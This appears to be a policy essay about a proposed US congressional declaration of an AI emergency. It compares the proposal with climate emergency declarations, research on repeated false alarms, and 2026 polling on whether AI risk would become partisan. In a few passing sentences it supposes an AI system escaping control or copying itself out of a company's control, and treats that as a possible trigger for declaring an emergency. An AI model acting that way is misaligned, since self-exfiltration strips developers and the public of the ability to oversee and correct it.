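A council that declares a climate emergency can start by cutting emissions from its own buildings and vehicles. Harvey-Scholes estimated that these generally produce less than 5% of the emissions in a council's area, but councils also influence planning, buses and waste. They can act in these areas even if the declaration has no legal force, which is the usual position in England according to FTB Chambers' *The Potential Legal Effect of Declarations of Climate Emergency*. Bloomington's council has nothing comparable to cut, because no company trains the world's most advanced AI models there. Its June resolution could only ask other governments to act, which was the part of the climate declarations with the fewest demonstrable results. The City of Darebin admitted in its *DCC Climate Emergency Councils Resource* (2019) that "we do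 not hold all the levers", and it counted on a growing number of councils to persuade state and federal governments.

Partial success is also worth less with AI. Every ton of emissions a council cuts helps the climate, even if other councils do nothing. But if only half of the world's governments restrained AI developers, a single company in one of the other countries could still build a system that escaped control.

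Congress is in a different position because it can regulate the leading American AI companies. The best comparisons for a congressional declaration are national legislatures such as Canada's and New Zealand's, which could change energy policy for a whole country. Far fewer national legislatures than councils have declared a climate emergency. Stacey cited a 2020 estimate of at least 38 countries, which is a small sample for drawing conclusions about a legislature that has binding powers and chooses not to use them.

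The timescales differ even more. Hoboken took two years to finish its plan and its emissions inventory. Councils that promised in 2019 to reach net zero by 2030 gave themselves 11 years, and campaigners had several elections to hold them to it. If an AI takeoff lasted four months, a government that responded to a declaration by commissioning a plan would probably not have it before the takeoff ended. But if a takeoff is still several years away, governments could act on a declaration made now at roughly the pace they followed the climate declarations, and still have time to hire specialists and draft a law on shutting down dangerous systems.

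## The record of repeated alarms, from tornado warnings to the WHO

The councils that declared a climate emergency had years to respond, but a later AI declaration might have to get people to act within weeks. Weather forecasters, security officials and the World Health Organization (WHO) have all sounded alarms repeatedly to the same audiences. Their experience gives some idea of how much a false alarm weakens the response to later ones, and of how people can stop responding to an alarm even though nobody has decided it was false.

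### Tornado warnings that are usually wrong

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms by the National Weather Service's count, meaning no tornado touched down in the warned area before the warning expired. People still take shelter, so a few false alarms are not enough to destroy the warnings' credibility.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined whether false alarms lead to more casualties, using records of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Their regression, which held other factors constant, found that where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill between 12% and 29% more people and injure between 14% and 32% more.

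Casualty records don't depend on memory, but they don't show what people did when they heard the warning. Regions with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the regression left out. Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and advance warning time had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

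For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews about what people had done in response to 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of the event. They compared the answers with each county's actual false alarm rate over three years. They estimated that a rate ten percentage points higher reduced the odds that someone took any protective action by about 18%. If 60% of people would otherwise have acted, about 55% would. The same increase reduced the odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, by about 39%.

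The 804 people lived in only 17 counties, so the study could compare just 17 false alarm rates. People in the high-rate counties may have done less because the storms there happened to look less threatening. Only 11% of the sampled households took part. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

The interviewees also had little idea how often the warnings were wrong. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the rate was above 50% in most areas. Their ratings did not predict whether they took protective action. This is odd if false alarms work as they do in the fable, where the villagers stay at home because they remember the earlier ones. People may pick up a relaxed attitude from their neighbors without counting false alarms, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

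Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no sign that actual false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado alerts. They surveyed 4,162 adults online in 12 southeastern states in 2016. The false alarm rate in participants' counties averaged about 87%, but participants put it at 39%. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings a county had received predicted whether people reported acting on an alert. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting, with odds about 8% higher for every ten-point increase in the perceived rate.

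Someone who goes to the basement at every warning has more chances to notice that no tornado came. Acting on warnings may therefore lead people to perceive false alarms, so it would be a mistake to conclude that false alarms make people more careful. Participants said that false alarms had left them more relieved and grateful than angry. When Lim and colleagues asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 44% agreed that they would be more critical of them. People can do both, and they don't always predict their own behavior well.

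### Why the tornado studies disagree

The studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter found an effect of actual false alarms on deaths, and Trainor and colleagues found one on recent behavior. Perceived false alarms had no clear effect in Trainor's interviews and were associated with more action in Lim's surveys. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* found no significant effect among 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture in Japan after a heavy rain warning in 2023, though a sample of that size could miss a moderate one.

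The studies still disagree about actual false alarms. Counties in Lim's surveys had received an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and for about 30% of participants every one had been false. A false alarm rate based on so few warnings depends heavily on chance, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Simmons and Sutter, by contrast, had 19 years of tornado data. Frequent false alarms probably do weaken the response to tornado warnings enough to matter when lives are at stake, but leave most of it intact.

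Failing to warn people can also damage trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied both kinds of error in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. As Lim and colleagues summarized the results, false alarms and undetected tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less inclined to respond to future warnings. A legislature that said nothing about AI before a disaster could therefore lose credibility too, which critics overlook when they consider only the harm from false alarms.

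In NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026), weather communication researcher Trujillo-Falcón said that the cry-wolf effect was weaker than one would expect. His team had found that fatigue depended less on how often warnings came than on whether they were repetitive or ineffective. If the same is true of AI, ten speeches that make the same general point could do more harm than several declarations about different events.

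However, sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing, so it is sensible even when the warning is probably false. Pausing the development of advanced AI would cost companies billions of dollars. People who tolerate a 75% false alarm rate for tornado warnings might not tolerate the same rate for declarations that call for such a pause.

### When a false alarm is expensive

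Hurricane evacuations are a better comparison in the burden they place on people, who have to leave home, pay for somewhere to stay and perhaps miss work. In 1996 South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports on interviews with 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach, which Dow and Susan Cutter organized at the entrances of large stores less than two weeks after Fran.

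Of these residents, 42% left for Bertha and 60% left for Fran, so the false alarm did not stop people from evacuating again. But Fran was the stronger storm, and the false alarm may still have kept some people home. The reasons people gave are more useful than these rates. Asked whether they would leave for another hurricane, 48% said it would depend, mostly on the storm, and 21% said no. Only a few of those who said no mentioned the recent false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% had stayed for both storms.

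Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role in decisions to evacuate, and she was more worried about officials' credibility. When residents named their most reliable source of information, between 15% and 18% chose the Weather Channel and between 6% and 8% chose the governor's office. Fewer than 2% of those who said "it depends" would base their decision on an official order. The survey had no figures from before Bertha, so it can't show that the false alarm caused this low reliance on officials. Residents may have preferred the Weather Channel because it gave them storm tracks and wind speeds, which they could use to judge the danger to their own homes.

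People with good independent information can respond sensibly to a danger even if they no longer trust whoever issues the warnings. That would be harder with AI, because much of the best evidence about a dangerous system would be inside the company that built it, and the public has no equivalent of a storm track to look at.

A laboratory experiment gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled how many false alarms each participant received. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people play a game in which they decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and not salting before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. For some participants, a computer aid recommended salting whenever the chance was at least 20%, and 29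 of its 45 recommendations (64%) were false alarms. For others, the threshold was 10%, and 38 of 56 recommendations (68%) were false alarms.

According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, people who received the nine extra false alarms trusted the warnings less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, and LeClerc and Joslyn described it as the first controlled evidence they knew of for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. The extra recommendations came on nights when salting wasn't worth the money, so some of the drop in compliance may have been good judgment.

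Slightly lowering the aid's false alarm rate had no significant effect on compliance. When the aid recommended salting only if the chance of a freeze was at least 40%, it missed 11 of the 18 nights when the roads froze, and people's decisions again got worse. Telling participants the probability of a freeze along with the advice led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

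Stating a probability helps because a warning of a 30% chance isn't wrong when nothing happens. A declaration could likewise state how likely its sponsors think a disaster is and over what period. People might trust that number less than a frost forecast, because nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system the way forecasters calculate the chance of frost. But if a senator said there was a one-in-ten chance within five years, a first year without a disaster wouldn't prove the senator wrong.

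### The color-coded terror alert

Six months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government introduced a public scale of terrorist threat with five levels: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. As with a nonbinding declaration, national leaders had no legal authority to order states, cities or companies to do anything specific when the level rose, so they had to persuade them that precautions were worth the cost (Shapiro and Cohen, *Color Bind*, 2007).

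The scale never went below yellow, or "elevated" risk. By mid-2007 the government had raised it to orange eight times, and none of those alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. The Department of Homeland Security's archived page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) shows the country still at yellow and the airlines at orange in November 2010.

Some evidence suggests that people stopped believing the alerts. In August 2004, during a presidential campaign, 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using them for political reasons. Shapiro and Cohen wrote that as the alerts lost credibility, the media treated them less seriously, which reduced their credibility further. They blamed the designers for assuming that the public would trust the government and for including no way to regain that trust. But they cited no earlier poll that asked the same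 question, so it isn't clear how many people were suspicious from the start.

Even people who believed the alerts would have struggled to act on them. The designers had planned for agencies and local officials to spend a year working out what they would do at each level, but the agencies turned to more urgent work and never wrote the protocols. When the level rose to orange in May 2003, the notice listed possible targets including nuclear plants, dams, gas stations, trains, bridges and banks, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. In a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60% to 80% of state and local organizations wanted more specific information about the type, place and time of the threat.

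Schneier (2009), in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, argued that an alert is ineffective if it creates vague dread without giving people anything to do. He compared the public's apathy to the way Californians feel about earthquakes. People can ignore a permanent danger on an ordinary day and still believe it is real, as Californians do.

The best evidence for separating disbelief from a lack of instructions comes from comparing how the public and institutions responded to the system. The Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force, which reviewed the system in 2009, found the public indifferent at best and at worst seriously lacking in confidence. But the task force judged that the system had worked reasonably well for governments and companies, especially once alerts named particular places and industries. These institutions still used the alerts after hearing the same ones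 as the public for seven years, and many had by then made their own plans for each level.

The comparison is imperfect because institutions employ people whose job is to respond to alerts, and some of them received private threat information. But the difference is hard to explain if repetition alone made the alerts less effective.

The color scale also combined how likely an attack was with how bad it would be. The American Psychological Association suggested separating the two, so that an alert might describe "a low probability of a high-severity event". Many people who worry about AI believe it poses roughly this kind of risk, which the single word "emergency" cannot convey.

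The Task Force split evenly over whether to keep the color-coded alert levels but agreed on other changes. It wanted alerts to name the region and industry in danger, give the public steps to take, and lapse after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified an extension. It also wanted the government to report afterwards on what had happened to the threat, which would have let officials explain a false alarm.

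In 2011 the government replaced the colors with alerts that describe a specific threat, recommend precautions and carry an expiry date. The announcement, in the City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*, promised to tell people about credible threats so they could keep themselves safe. It is hard to say whether the change won back the public's attention, because the new system issued no alerts for years. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) described it as silent since it began. Late in 2015 the department added a bulletin for general threats that did not meet the standard for an alert, evidently because officials still wanted a way to say that the danger had risen when they could not say where or when.

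### The WHO's declaration of 30 January 2020

The WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" on the advice of an expert committee. The organization made eight such declarations between 2009 and 2024, for H1N1 influenza, polio, Ebola (twice), Zika, COVID-19 and mpox (twice). The declarations come with recommendations that governments don't have to follow.

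The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China. This was about as early a warning as supporters of an AI declaration could hope for, but many governments did little until March. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the episode at the request of the WHO's member states, concluded in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that February 2020 had been a lost month in which too many countries chose to wait and see. It also thought the WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, when the expert committee first met.

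Fatigue with earlier alarms is one possible explanation. The 2009 H1N1 outbreak was milder than many people had feared. Governments had vaccine they did not need, and European politicians accused the WHO of exaggerating the outbreak. Most countries also had few cases during the Ebola and Zika emergencies. By 2020, a European health minister could have heard five WHO emergency declarations without needing to do much about any of them.

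But several of the governments that moved fastest in 2020 were in East and Southeast Asia, where officials remembered SARS in 2003 or, in South Korea, an outbreak of MERS in 2015. They had heard the same declarations as other governments, but they had also seen a similar disease spread at home and had prepared for the next one. This suggests that lack of experience and preparation slowed other governments more than fatigue did, although the faster governments also had more travelers from China and so more reason to hurry.

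The WHO's instructions were also weak. On 30 January it advised all countries to prepare to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts, but it did not tell them to impose particular measures by a particular date, and it advised against restricting travel. A government that believed the WHO could still think it was complying by reviewing its plans.

Many governments acted around 11 March, when the WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the international health rules then. They would probably have acted that week whatever the WHO had called it, because there were already about 118,000 known cases in 114 countries and Italy had locked down. The timing is therefore weak evidence that a stronger term can prompt action when "emergency" does not. In the climate experiments, too, the choice of term barely changed people's concern.

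The WHO's members decided that one level of alarm wasn't enough, and in June 2024 they agreed to amend the rules by adding a higher one, the "pandemic emergency". It covers an infectious disease that is spreading widely across several countries or is very likely to, exceeds or threatens to exceed what their health systems can handle, causes or threatens serious social and economic disruption, and requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for the countries that accepted them, but the new level doesn't let the WHO order a government to do anything. It helps people distinguish a regional outbreak from a global one, but does little about the lack of instructions on how to respond.

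A legislature that wanted to warn about AI now could similarly reserve a stronger term for later. It might declare a "serious risk" in 2026 and define the events that would justify declaring an emergency, such as a system copying itself out of a company's control. This would reduce the risk of devaluing the word "emergency", though the milder declaration would probably get less attention.

False alarms can also affect the people who sound them. After the criticism over H1N1, the WHO waited until August 2014 to declare an emergency over the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which it had known about since March. Critics then said it had been too slow. Nobody can be sure that the earlier criticism caused the delay, but *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because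 they expect blame if nothing happens. If Sanders is ridiculed for years over his declaration, the next senator with better evidence may hesitate, even if the public would have listened.

### National emergencies that rarely end

American presidents have kept some of the 48 or so current national emergencies in force for decades. By law, each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal only requires issuing a short notice, and presidents usually do. Because they can renew indefinitely, the one-year limit does little to remind people that an emergency is supposed to be temporary.

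The National Emergencies Act also requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. For more than 40 years neither chamber held such a vote. Members had little reason to, because they generally supported the financial sanctions on foreign governments and individuals that most of the emergencies allow. The lack of votes is therefore weak evidence of fatigue. Sanctions emergencies also never required the public to do anything. Their instructions are for banks and exporters, who follow them closely because they face penalties if they don't.

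Congress paid attention once a president used an emergency to do something that many members opposed. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to spend money on a wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both chambers voted to end it within a month, the Senate by 59 to 41, but the House then failed to override Trump's veto. Polls showed that most Americans disapproved of the declaration. In 2023 Congress ended the COVID-19 national emergency about a month before the Biden administration had planned to. In 2025 the Senate voted to end the emergencies that Trump had used to impose tariffs on Canada and Brazil.

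These votes show that Congress could still notice a new declaration after decades of routine ones. However, it was reacting to the use of emergency powers, which a nonbinding declaration does not grant. The COVID-19 emergency also fits poorly with the claim that overuse has weakened the word "emergency". About 30 national emergencies were already in force when Trump declared it in March 2020, and there was little sign that this made people take the disease less seriously. They could see hospitals filling up and schools closing, and they learned far more from that than from the declaration.

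The weakening of the word "emergency" through repeated use should therefore matter most when the audience has little other information, as might happen in a fast takeoff.

### Expiry, instructions and levels

The alarms that lost their audience's attention had several features in common, as the table shows.

| Alarm | How it ends | Instructions | Levels | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado warning | Expires, usually within an hour | Take shelter now | A watch, then a warning | Somewhat weaker where false alarms are common, in some studies |
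| Color-coded terror alert | No expiry; never fell below yellow | Few for the public, more for institutions | Five on paper, mostly two in use | Public indifferent; institutions kept using it |
| WHO declaration on COVID-19 | Regular reviews; ended in May 2023 | General advice | One | Many governments waited for weeks |
| US national emergencies | One year, but renewable without limit | None for most of the public | One | Little notice until a president used one for something contested |

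Tornado warnings are the most frequent of these alarms and most of them are false, but they have lost less of the public's attention than the terror alert did. This may be because they end quickly and tell people what to do, or because people can often see and hear the danger and responding takes very little effort. Four kinds of alarm are too few to show how much each feature matters, or whether differences in these features caused the loss of attention.

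The evidence is strongest for including instructions with an alarm, because institutions with plans kept using the terror alerts after the public had lost interest. The evidence for graded levels is weaker. The terror alert system had more levels than any of the other alarm systems, but they were of little use because the government never lowered the alert below yellow.

Repeated false alarms can make people distrust even a warning they understand. In Carnation, a town in Washington State below a large dam, people know exactly what the siren means and where to go. But after repeated false alarms, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". The evidence is anecdotal, but waiting for confirmation would be the most harmful reaction if a government had only weeks to respond to an AI system.

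Sanders's declaration had no expiry date, instructions for the public or levels of alarm, but a legislature could easily include them. It could declare an emergency for six months, tell named agencies what to prepare, and list the events that would lead it to renew the declaration or raise the alarm level. If nothing happened in those six months, opponents would say the emergency was over. But the expiry date would also give the sponsors a set time to explain what they had learned, which the terror alert did not provide.

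## Polls, votes and party cues on whether AI risk would become partisan

A declaration with clear instructions and an expiry date could still fail if people judge it by the party of whoever made it. American voters had not split along party lines over AI when Sanders spoke in December 2026. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but majorities of both wanted more regulation, and many politicians in both parties were still working out what to say.

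### How far apart voters were

Giella's report on Sanders's speech cited two polls, only one of which was about catastrophe. The other, by Gallup, found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, but people can oppose a data center because of noise or electricity bills without worrying about superintelligence.

For the other poll, Politico's, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Among 2024 voters, 70% of those who chose Kamala Harris and 60% of those who chose Trump saw at least a moderate risk.

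The same poll offered a choice between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. Respondents preferred the pause by 48% to 31%, with support from 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. The wording probably increased support for a pause, since it implied that people would keep the AI they already had. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reported that Politico's respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

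Other pollsters also found a gap between the parties, but its size depended on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center at the University of Chicago. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from the week before. *Trump and AI* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters polled in mid-September, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's topline report on AI (2026) covers 1,320 adults polled in the summer. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favors stricter rules.

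| What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| There is too little regulation of AI (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Development should pause (The Express Tribune; Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| The government should review the most advanced models before release (Star-Telegram) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
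| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune; Harris and Trump voters) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is smallest on whether safety matters, which is easy to agree with, and largest on whether the risks are very serious. The parties may therefore differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry at all. Someone who sees a moderate risk might accept safety rules but still think that declaring an emergency exaggerates the danger.

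Support for a ban on superintelligence depends heavily on the alternative. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported 68% support for the bill, which combines a pause and a ban, in polling by the progressive firm Data for Progress. But in *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no regulation, the AI Policy Institute found that 63% chose a temporary ban and 17% chose no rules. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing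 powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted companies to slow down.

Sanders's remedy is therefore popular when people compare it with doing nothing, but a more moderate one is more popular. A declaration tied to the ban starts with fewer potential supporters than one tied to safety standards, even before accounting for the sponsor's party.

International cooperation divides the parties more sharply. In May, Fox News (2026) reported that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred it to act alone. The Bloomington resolution and the Sanders bill both call for international agreements, the element most likely to lose Republican support.

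### Neither party owned the issue

Polls differed on which party voters trusted more on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead. According to Labow, 39% chose neither party in an AP-NORC poll that offered that option, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. A party that "owned" the issue would lead in most of these polls.

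Most voters also did not treat AI as a reason to choose a party. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The poll was taken in early summer, before the warnings and incidents of September, so the 6% figure may have risen. People who rarely think about an issue usually have weak opinions on it, which a familiar politician can change more easily.

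President Trump gave Republican voters mixed signals that autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). At the end of the month he met the heads of leading AI companies at a summit. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

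Republicans had not simply adopted his view. In a Public First poll for Politico that was under way on the day of the "hoax" remark, most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Ten days later, just over half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. Many of the unsure may not have known what the policy was, in which case they could still follow him in either direction once he took a clearer position.

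Democratic leaders were not united behind Sanders either. Axios asked likely Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported his push to pause AI, and none answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). It also found that many Republicans and some Democrats who had been friendly to AI companies and their data centers were trying to prove they were tough on AI. In 2026, part of the Democratic Party's progressive wing supported a ban on superintelligence, but Republicans had not yet heard the whole party endorse one.

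### Coalitions with conservatives in them

Some people on the American right have already joined campaigns against superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Axios noted that Sanders and Bannon had also both opposed data centers.

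Lawmakers in Britain and Canada have formed broader coalitions. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reported on a letter urging Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party and elsewhere. They included John McDonnell from Labour's left, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and 14 other former ministers. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

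ControlAI, the campaign group that published the letter, also has a Canadian statement calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. At least three Liberal and four Conservative MPs have signed it, along with seven senators and a member of the Bloc Québécois who signed on behalf of the party's MPs. One of the Liberals, Steven Guilbeault, was an environmental campaigner before entering politics, and the Conservatives include Arnold Viersen, a social conservative from Alberta.

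These lists show that concern about superintelligence need not be confined to the left. But as with Bloomington's resolution, signing carried little political risk, so the lists are weaker evidence of how the lawmakers would vote on a politically riskier measure. Party leaders in both countries also had little reason to attack the campaigns while they were small.

Both texts present superintelligence as a threat to national security, a subject on which conservatives are used to supporting strong government action. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, described the American bill differently, as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control. That language probably appeals to people who already dislike billionaires, but it also shows conservatives that the bill comes from a familiar opponent.

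The sponsors' identities also suggest that AI risk would become partisan. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) called him and Sanders "leading progressive lawmakers". The conservative site Townhall tagged Bolt's story on the emergency speech "Democrat Party", although Sanders is an independent. Readers could therefore learn which side the declaration came from before learning anything about AI.

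### How a sponsor's party changes opinions

A hypothetical Republican voter thinks AI might be dangerous but has never considered what Congress should do about it. She hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. She has disagreed with him about taxes and health care for years, so she guesses that she would dislike this idea too and moves from mild support to mild opposition. Her congressman notices that voters like her are turning against the ban and speaks against it. Other Republicans hear the argument from someone they trust, and more of them come to oppose the ban. Eventually, Republicans who still support it stop mentioning it to avoid looking disloyal.

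Psychologists have tested the first step by changing which party appears to support a policy. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen had university students read about a welfare program that paid a family with one child either $250 or about $800 a month. Without information about the parties' positions, liberal students preferred the generous version and conservative students the strict one. Other students also read that one party strongly supported the program and the other strongly opposed it. These students followed their own party, so liberals favored even the strict version if Democrats supported it, and conservatives favored even the generous one if Republicans did. They still believed they had judged the program on its details.

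Few real audiences would hear such clear information about the parties. The students also read about a single program and had no chance to discuss it. John Bullock found weaker party effects in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), where participants read more detailed descriptions of proposed health care changes. The content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. Party cues therefore matter most when people know little else. A short claim such as "AI is an emergency" gives people much less to judge than a bill that specifies when the government may shut a system down.

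The president's opinion may matter more than a senator's. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested Trump's influence on Republicans in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Because Trump had at various times supported both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, they could truthfully tell some Republicans that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. By analogy, a clear endorsement of AI restrictions from Trump could outweigh Sanders's association with them, and a clear attack could do more damage than the declaration itself.

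Issues can also become partisan quickly outside the laboratory. The Green New Deal was a plan to create jobs while moving the country to clean energy, led in the House by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, another progressive. Abel Gustafson and colleagues tracked opinion about it in *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (2019). In December 2018, most voters had heard nothing about the plan, and 64% of Republicans supported it after reading a short description that did not mention its Democratic sponsors. By April 2019, the plan had become national news and Republican support had fallen to 44%, while Democratic support had barely changed. Opposition was strongest among the Republicans who had heard most about the plan.

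The drop of 20 points in four months is a reason to be cautious about relying on the AI polls from September. But Republicans had also learned more about the plan's contents and possible cost, so some may have changed their minds on the merits. Most of what they heard came from opponents, including commentators on Fox News. Sanders's declaration might have less effect on Republican opinion if conservative media ignored it, or if commentators such as Bannon continued to attack AI companies.

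### The climate emergency resolution of 2019

Sanders has tried this approach before. In July 2019 he, Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Earl Blumenauer of Oregon introduced a resolution stating that there was a climate emergency that demanded a "massive-scale mobilization". Like the British motion two months earlier, it would have had no legal force. Dozens of Democrats cosponsored it in the House, but no Republican did in either chamber. Neither chamber voted on it, even though Democrats controlled the House.

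The resolution could hardly have created the party divide on climate change, which was already wide. In January 2019, 67% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress. A year later, in *As Economic Concerns Recede, Environmental Protection Rises on the Public's Policy Agenda* (2020), Pew put the figures at 78% and 21%. The gap grew from 46 points to 57 only because more Democrats considered climate change a top priority.

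If the resolution contributed to that change, it made the issue more important to its sponsors' own voters without provoking a visible backlash among Republicans. But the same year also included the Green New Deal, large school strikes and a presidential primary in which Democrats competed over climate plans. Any of these probably reached more people than a resolution that never got a vote. Republican concern was also already so low that it could not have fallen much.

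This last point makes the precedent less reassuring for AI. In 2019, only a small minority of Republicans could still be put off by a climate emergency. In September 2026, more than half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, so many more of them could change their minds. The Green New Deal in late 2018 is a better comparison in this respect because it also began with support from most Republicans.

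The sponsors tried again in February 2021 with a bill that would have required the president to declare a national emergency over the climate. By then Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers, but the bill did not get a vote either. The earlier resolution had given its supporters a text and a list of allies, but too few members of either party backed it to pass anything stronger. Congress passed a large climate law in August 2022 with no Republican votes. That law worked mainly through subsidies and tax credits and did not require an emergency declaration.

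President Biden never formally declared a climate emergency. When a Weather Channel interviewer asked him in August 2023 whether he would, he said he had "already done that", and when pressed, that he had "practically speaking". He pointed to the climate law, among other measures. Campaigners who wanted him to use emergency powers, for example to restrict oil exports, were dismayed.

Biden's remark shows how loose talk of an emergency can blur the difference between a formal declaration and general concern. A future president under pressure over AI could likewise say that the country had "practically" declared an emergency, and point to speeches and voluntary agreements. But Biden had legal and political reasons not to formally declare one, including the risk of losing in court and the price of gasoline. The ambiguous word was a convenient answer, but it probably did not decide the policy.

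### Would a Republican sponsor prevent it?

The obvious way to keep a declaration from being seen as partisan is to have a sponsor from each party. A Republican who hears that both Sanders and a Republican senator call AI an emergency can't tell from their parties alone what to think, and has to consider the argument or look for another cue. The Kill Switch Act already has a sponsor from each party. A nonbinding declaration needs less agreement than that bill, so its supporters should be able to find a Republican sponsor if they are willing to leave out the ban and the attacks on oligarchs.

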